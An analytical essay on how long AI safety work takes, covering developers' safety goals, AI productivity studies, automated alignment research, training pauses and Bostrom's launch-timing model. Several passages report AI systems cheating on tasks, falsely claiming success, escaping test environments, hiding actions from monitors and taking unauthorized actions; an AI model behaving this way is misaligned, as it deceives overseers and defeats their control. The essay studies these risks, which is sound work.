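At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to keep than a promise to solve a research problem, because it only required companies to publish a document. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the Paris summit, xAI published only a draft, and several others published nothing in time. A published framework may still be weak, so even if every company had met the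 deadline, that would have shown little about how quickly companies can make AI safe.

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, companies had until August 2026 to meet the main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission had asked standards bodies to spell out by April 2025 what companies would have to do, but that work continued into 2026. The EU then postponed the duties until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most companies covered by the December 2027 deadline have 40 months to prepare instead of 24. The late standards were one reason for the postponement, but many companies had also lobbied for lighter rules.

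In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a more capable model needed safeguards that were not ready. The promise set no date for the safeguards, so a delay in building them would also delay the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier versions on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change seems to have more to do with competition than with how long safeguards take, but it makes late safeguards more dangerous because Anthropic may now proceed without them.

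### Anthropic's dated goals

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy moved the company's plans for safety work into a separate roadmap. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. In the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic reserves the right to change these goals but says it will try not to weaken one simply because the company cannot meet it.

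Even so, the roadmap is better evidence than a list of famous promises, because Anthropic published the goals in advance and reports what happened to each. The table, based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), gives the first precise target date for each piece of work.

| Goal | First target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
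| Choose and start security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then largely achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved on time |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
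| Find ways round its filters at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals on time or no more than about a week late, a much better record than that of the students who predicted when they would finish their theses. But several of the goals were only reports or first steps, and Anthropic chose the goals and judged whether it had met them.

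On 2 April, Anthropic set a target of 15 May for finishing the security study. That allowed 43 days, but the study took 181, about four times as long as planned. Anthropic had moved people to other security work that it thought would do more good, so the delay does not show that the study needed 181 days of effort. Anthropic was also too pessimistic about isolated networks. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future.

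Anthropic retired the goal closest to alignment research. It had been moderately confident of meeting most of this goal, and highly confident only about the parts of its alignment assessments that did not use interpretability. It made interpretability part of its assessments but tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped a regular review of its training data because the review had found nothing that existing checks missed.

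Some of the remaining dates may be too late even if Anthropic meets them. It aims to make broad improvements in security by July 2027, but it thinks AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

Neither table can show how long safety work usually overruns. People remember promises that a company broke in public better than those it quietly kept, and some deadlines have not yet arrived. Cancelled work is also hard to count. OpenAI ended its Superalignment team after ten of the planned 48 months, so it is unknown how long the research would have taken. Leaving such cases out would hide failures, but counting them as delays would wrongly suggest that they ran out of time rather than support.

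### How much programmers expected AI to help

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI to do much of the alignment research, and similar plans remain popular. Such plans depend on forecasting how much time AI will save, which people have misjudged even for their own work.

In early 2025, METR tested how well 16 experienced programmers could forecast the time their work would take (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for it.

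Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, while experts in machine learning had predicted a cut of 38% and economists 39%.

After the study, the programmers still mistakenly believed that AI had reduced their task time by 20%. The novices in the virus laboratory trial, by contrast, came to think that AI helped them less than they had first believed. Programmers may find it harder to judge AI's effect because they never do the same task both with and without it.

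The trial is now best read as a test of the forecasts, which were wrong even about the direction of the effect. It does not show that AI slows programmers down today, because it used tools from the first half of 2025. The programmers also knew their projects well, which left AI less to add, and only 44% had previously used the main AI tool in the trial. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this kind of work.

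METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include zero change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. For example, if AI halves the time a programmer needs for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she holds back two of the four tasks it speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 12.5%.

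An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated time savings of about 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions. The higher estimates use assumptions that deliberately favour AI to test how much the missing tasks and people might matter.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much. AI can speed up tasks that people would otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble.

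METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have put too much weight on it. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave very high answers. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Most people who received the survey by email did not answer, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

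Even if AI really tripled programming speed, a safety project would speed up by less than that. Suppose a safeguard would take three years to build without AI, and 40% of that time is programming. If AI triples the speed of only the programming, the project takes 2.2 years.

AI also speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. METR's researchers estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. If AI cuts the time needed to develop a safeguard from three years to 2.2, but cuts the time until a dangerous capability arrives from four years to two, the safeguard will be more than two months late instead of a year early.

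### How automated research could give false assurance

Even if AI greatly shortens safety research, people still have to decide whether to trust the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to sabotage the work.

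Under one plan, each generation of AI helps people study the next. The research leads to a safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the system and uses it to help study its successor.

They start from the premise that such an assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, then argue that it depends on judgments that people tend to get wrong and cannot easily check. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as its answers in an honesty test or the behaviour of a weaker model, and judge how much these reveal about the system.

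Researchers also have to combine many uncertain results. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a system is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten papers in effect repeat one piece of evidence, the odds against scheming are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%.

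Partial dependence can be almost as serious. Suppose the papers are independent except for one shared assumption about how AI systems work. If that assumption still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the chance of scheming is about 5%, fifty times the figure from treating the papers as fully independent. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments gives the same result. The combined assessment could be badly overconfident even if each paper's reasoning is correct given its assumptions.

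Human researchers make these mistakes too, as the Reactor Safety Study's narrow margins of error showed. The next premise is that AI's mistakes will be harder for people to catch. If developers train AI on human approval, it learns to avoid the errors reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors will be ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI working as a researcher gives a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the file is a test for scheming.

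Copies of the same model can produce more papers than people have time to check, and later solutions might depend on ideas that humans cannot follow. The copies are also likely to share the same blind spots. For example, Anthropic reviewed its training data for serious departures from the company's principles that Claude could detect, and found nothing new. This could mean that the data had no serious problems, or that it had problems Claude cannot recognise.

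In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues' last premise is that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a developer who relies on a mistaken assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

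They conclude that AI has to become reliable at these judgments before people depend on it for them. It might learn from similar tasks that people can check, but someone would need to know that the skill carries over. People could also break a hard judgment into easier ones, but combining the answers would bring back the problem of shared errors.

The claim that AI's errors will be harder to catch than human ones has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to find. They do not measure how many errors survive review or compare that number with the errors in human research. Developers could have models from several companies check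 one another, though models trained on much of the same data may still make similar mistakes.

A planner who uses AI to speed up alignment research could easily leave out the extra time needed to check the work, though the argument does not include a forecast of how long the research will take. Suppose a project needs ten months of experiments and two months of checking. AI reduces the experiments to one month, so the planner promises the result in three. If the larger and less familiar body of work takes six months to check, the project takes seven months. That is still five months less than without AI, but more than twice as long as promised.

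### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

Automated researchers have done well where they could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

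Five AI researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The AI researchers could see one another's scores and build on methods that worked.

The score measured how far the method closed the gap between a model's original behaviour and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests using a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

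For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the selected methods reduced bad behaviour in most of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check. The failures were not necessarily solved, however. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

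Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours to develop each one. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scores were noisy, so picking the highest overstates how well the AI researchers did. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how many months of ordinary human research those 6.4 hours replaced.

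In a further test with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on that kind of audit, the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result is evidence that AI can do part of this work in days, but not that the rest of Anthropic's process was unnecessary.

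Anthropic had similar success with its goal of finding ways round its own filters. Its automated system matched or beat the best outside tester in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, while the outside testers took weeks to months. A successful attack on a filter is easy to recognise, so AI can try many approaches and keep the ones that work.

These results are consistent with Bowkis and colleagues' expectation that AI will do well on tasks with clear measures of success. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because good tests for them already existed. People had decided what to measure and checked the tests before the 48 hours began. The AI researchers did not have to judge whether a model that passed all the tests was safe to release.

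Chen and colleagues found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded those attempts. In most of them, an AI researcher had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the AI researchers did not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a later system might.

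The search was also fast because the experiments were short. At half an hour each, 150 methods need 75 hours of training, or 15 hours if five run at once. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI system has worked on its own for days. If each experiment took two days, testing 150 methods five at a time would take 60 days, even if the AI researchers thought of every method instantly. The search also could not begin until someone had noticed the failure and built a test for it.

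## Forecasts of what a pause or slowdown would cost and how long it would last

When safety work runs late, a developer or a government can try to make time for it by slowing AI development. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, how much safety work people do in the meantime, what benefits the world gives up, and how soon rivals catch up. People who argue about pauses often treat these four forecasts as one.

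Suppose a company stops training new models for six months. Its researchers keep improving their methods, so the pause delays its next dangerous capability by only two months. Its safety team completes one month of planned work because an unexpected security fault takes up the rest of its time. A rival that was three months behind is now one month behind. A forecast of a six-month pause would have been exactly right, but on its own it would be of little use in judging whether the pause was worth it.

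### Research pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They wanted time to assess the hazards and proposed a conference early the next year. The conference met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced most of the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The pause lasted about seven months, roughly as its organisers had intended. The US government didn't issue its detailed rules until June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

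Later pauses were harder to end. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The halt lasted 369 days. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. It set no end date, saying the pause would last until it had a new policy. Its advisers made their recommendations in May 2016, and the government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. By then it had exempted about half of the 21 projects it first stopped, so the pause was only partial.

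If a pause lasts until officials finish a task, such as writing new rules, then underestimating how long the task will take means underestimating the pause. The recombinant DNA moratorium avoided this because the scientists lifted most of it at a conference, before the government had finished its rules. Three cases are too few to estimate a typical overrun, but they show that a pause can last much longer than people expect when one funder or a small group of scientists controls the research.

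### Pauses in AI

Competing companies are harder to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced such a pause and no government imposed one.

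Even full compliance with the six-month pause might have delayed AI by much less than six months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, and most of its rivals took until 2024 to match GPT-4. A company that wasn't going to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 in those six months could have joined the pause without changing its plans.

Companies did pause some training in 2026, after their own agents had got into other organisations' systems.

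| Pause | Length stated at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards, with a conference planned for early 1975 | Mostly lifted after about 7 months |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 38 months |
| Systems more powerful than GPT-4, 2023 | At least 6 months | Never began |
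| OpenAI: training of models meant for release, summer 2026 | None published | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September 2026 | No date | 11 days |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Still in force at the start of December |

OpenAI announced its summer pause on 18 August, when it already knew the pause had lasted two weeks, so that figure does not test a forecast. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards.

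The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had used the time to test its own defences with teams of agents, which found unknown software flaws and escaped from some of the test environments. It fixed these faults before resuming training. Three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

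The two pauses at OpenAI therefore produced real security work but were much too short for most alignment research. Eleven days is enough to repair a known fault, but automated researchers would need 60 days of experiments for the harder failures that Chen and colleagues expect.

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Its later delay was a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining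 is the first and usually largest stage of training. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it has already fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses.

Outsiders can't confirm how long this delay really is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, though its author believes that Anthropic moved something. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

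It is also unclear how much these pauses have cost. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading, and that the share price rose about 7% on the morning Anthropic announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the pause, but it also gives no sign that they expected the pause to be expensive.

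### How much a pause delays dangerous capabilities

A six-week pause may delay dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better algorithms in the meantime. The training run will then use better methods than it would have in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

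Anthropic's other new measure may matter more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer because the waits for successive models add up.

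Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for that wait are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All these figures come from a computer model of AI progress that nobody can test directly, because nobody will see how fast AI would have advanced without the delay. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so his low estimates deserve as much caution as a company's description of its own sacrifice.

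The longer a pause delays a company's dangerous systems, the more ground the company tends to lose to rivals. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the pause sets Anthropic back six weeks, it could use up half of a three-month lead. If Lifland is right, Anthropic loses only two or three days of its lead, but it also gains only that much time before its own systems become dangerous. A critic can't consistently call the pause a sham because it barely slows Anthropic and also say that it lets a rival win the race.

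A company can do more safety work without gaining time by moving people to it. Anthropic says its delay allowed it to put more staff on safety and monitoring. The number of people moved may therefore matter more than the length of the delay, and a pause of any length will achieve little if the same people keep doing the same work.

### A model of the benefits lost

The benefits that a delay postpones are even harder to forecast than its length. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh them against the danger. He asks when to launch a superintelligence if the aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives, leaving future generations out of the calculation.

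Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, it ends ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives the longer expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of failure. This is true even if x is 97%.

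That figure depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. The original figure also depends on ruling out a later launch. If people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, delaying is usually better in the model, unless the risk is already low or falling very slowly.

In a simplified version of the model, the risk of failure starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting one more year is worthwhile as long as the fall in the risk outweighs the chance of dying in that year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

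P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). With these values P* is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best delay |
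|---|---|
| None (risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year) | 9.4 years |
| Risk starts at 20% | 8 months |
| Risk falls by 1% a year | None |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 3.9 years |
| Risk falls by 90% a year | 1.7 years |
| People value each future year 3% less than the year before | 11.3 years |
| Success gives 60 more years of life instead of 1,400 | 19.5 years |
| 0.76% of people die each year instead of 2.5% | 20 years |

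The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. A long delay gains little if progress is very fast, because most of the safety benefit comes early, or if progress is very slow, because waiting does little to improve safety. A forecaster who overestimates how fast safety research will progress can therefore recommend a delay that is either too long or too short.

The death rate in the last row is probably more realistic for the next few years. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it treats the risk of death as constant, and a constant risk has to be that high to give an average of 40 more years of life. Most people die when they are old, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because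 the people now alive would age during the delay and their death rate would rise. Even so, assuming a constant risk may halve the recommended delay.

Bostrom also considers a launch in two stages. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, and then to slow down as they run out of easy improvements. In many of his scenarios it is best to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. The pause would come when a company has most to gain from going ahead, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

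If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best policy in his model is a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. The tests in his example are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80% of the time and three in a row about half the time. But repeated failures would still show that a system was very dangerous, and the developer would then wait longer. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if safety progress is disappointing is similar, except that Anthropic decides what counts as disappointing.

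Many people object to the model's focus on people now alive rather than its arithmetic. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a much longer delay can be worthwhile. In the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he left this perspective out and that a full judgment would have to consider other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

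More conventional forecasts predict much smaller losses from delay. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that one more year of scientific progress raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. It also attributes about 56% of the recent rise in life expectancy to science, or about ten weeks of extra life for each year of research. In Bostrom's model, if the chance of failure is 50%, the average person loses 17.5 years of expected life from a year's delay (2.5% × 50% × 1,400), about 90 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from the forecast that superintelligence would end ageing. A pause in AI would also leave most other science running.

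In a 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra income.

Suppose AI would make everyone a hundred times richer if it didn't kill them, and people value a year of ordinary life at five times a year's income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should accept a risk of death of up to 48%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should accept no more than about 17%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer.

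McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it would leave people exposed to those threats for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is low.

### Rivals and verification

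Forecasts of how soon rivals would catch up usually start from how far behind they are. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months.

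These lags can mislead in two ways. A rival that learns from the leader's published models may slow down when the leader stops publishing, so it could take longer than seven months to close a seven-month gap. Companies also keep their best systems private for a time. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A comparison of released models would have missed that lead while Mythos was private.

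The lag also limits how much time a single company can gain for everyone else. If the leader pauses for six months while a rival three months behind keeps going, the rival builds the first dangerous system, only three months later than the leader would have. The delay reaches six months only if the rival slows down too.

Rivals are more likely to agree to that if they can check one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised this in September and agreed in October to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices, so companies can arrange access within weeks. Turning access into reliable checks takes longer, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

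The time needed to build verification between countries depends heavily on what inspectors need to see. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors began work in July 1988. They were counting large objects at known sites, and both countries already had spy satellites. The treaty to ban nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, needed a new worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and about a tenth of it was still unfinished almost thirty years later. The work was less urgent because the treaty never came into force, and the unfinished network has still detected North Korea's tests.

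Under an agreement to pause or slow AI development, inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre fairly soon after a government let them in. They would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, especially if the owner refused to reveal its software. Some proposals rely on new security features inside the chips. Manufacturers would need time to design and make chips with these features and to replace those already in use.

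If governments begin this work only after they have agreed to slow down, they may underestimate how long it will take, as planners do with other large technical projects. Suppose they expect a dangerous capability in three years and a verification system in one, which would give them two years of reliable restraint. If the system takes two and a half years, they will have only six months.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

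In his September essay, Amodei writes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels and they used that time for alignment. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he considers today's models an almost endless source of insight. Bostrom's argument for pausing after the real system exists also rests on the idea that researchers can learn more about safety from more capable systems.

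Amodei hopes for the extra time but does not say how likely it is. His own estimates suggest that gaining it would take a very large slowdown. In the same essay, he worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If a critical capability is 12 months away, progress would have to slow to half its current pace to gain one year, and to a third to gain two. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei recommends would gain two to five months.

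If the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, an extra year would use it up and two years would exceed it. The hope of gaining that time therefore depends on China slowing down as well. International coordination is the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan, and he admits that some steps may be much harder than others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he wants a slowdown large enough to gain the extra time, but not a halt.

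What researchers could achieve in that time is also uncertain. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, two extra years reduce it only to about 16%. If research halves the risk each year, two years reduce it to 5%, which would be a great reduction. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Developers' past estimates of safety work give some reason to agree with him, though a year or two could still be valuable if it lowered the risk by a few percentage points.

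Some of the time gained by a slowdown may be lost when it ends. McAleese mentions the danger of a hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate while developers are barred from using them to train larger models. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year and an agreement stops larger training runs for two years without limiting chip purchases. When the agreement ends, a developer can train a model with four times as much computing power as before, and researchers will never have studied the models that would have come in between. Governments could prevent this by limiting chips as well, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, but they would then need to maintain the agreement for longer than the planned two years.

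## Whether evidence about planners carries over to AI decisions

Planners' poor record suggests a simple rule for AI policy, which is to assume that things are worse than the forecasts imply. The argument for that rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who plan difficult work tend to underestimate its time, cost and difficulty.
2. People who forecast AI's risks and plan safety measures are in the same position as those planners.
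3. Their errors run the same way for every quantity that matters to a decision.
4. Decision-makers should therefore shift all their estimates towards caution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes a related argument in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compares a responsible project that builds an aligned AGI with one that cuts every corner, assuming both have the same ideas and computing power. He expects the responsible project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Most of his reasons come from engineering. A space probe needs extra testing because nobody can repair it after launch, and NASA has paid about a hundred times the usual cost per line for nearly faultless code. He thinks people who expect alignment to add very little time have forgotten to correct for optimism, as any experienced software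 manager would.

These examples are good evidence that working safely takes longer than working carelessly, but not that planners underestimate how much longer. NASA may have budgeted accurately for its expensive code. Yudkowsky also picked cases that fit his point, so we can't infer the average from them.

The record of large projects supports the claim about planners well enough, even if part of the average overrun comes from how governments choose projects. But the cause of the overruns matters when applying the claim to AI. A government that picks whichever of five companies promises the earliest safeguard will tend to pick an underestimate, just as a city does when it takes the lowest bid. If it instead averages a panel's forecasts, it avoids this selection effect, so a correction based on construction overruns could be too large.

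### Forecasting one's own work and other people's

People are too optimistic about their own work but tend to allow too much time for other people's, so the second premise applies better to a company forecasting its own safeguard than to a professor forecasting when some company will build a dangerous system. If a government takes the safeguard's date from the company building it and the dangerous capability's date from outside experts, the first may be too early and the second too late. Both errors would leave the government with less time to spare than it thinks, so caution would be right even though the outside experts are not forecasting their own work. If both dates came from the company, both might be too early, and the government could have more or less time than it thinks, depending on which error was larger.

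Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* lists several other biases that could affect developers. They may overestimate their control over a system, keep going with a failing design because they have already invested in it, or come to like a system simply because they work with it every day. They may also think their own system is less dangerous than other people's, which is a form of overplacement. Critch chose effects that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments, because many others had not.

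None of those experiments involved people judging an advanced AI system, though. Another bias Critch includes is that people's intuitions barely respond to the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, so without careful analysis they could overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk. He focuses on underestimates because they are the more dangerous error, but he doesn't show that they are more common.

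### The direction of the errors

If people underestimate how hard everything is, they also underestimate how hard it is to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky mentions the story that early AI researchers assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He treats it as a reason to allow more time for alignment, but it is just as good a reason to expect powerful AI to take longer too.

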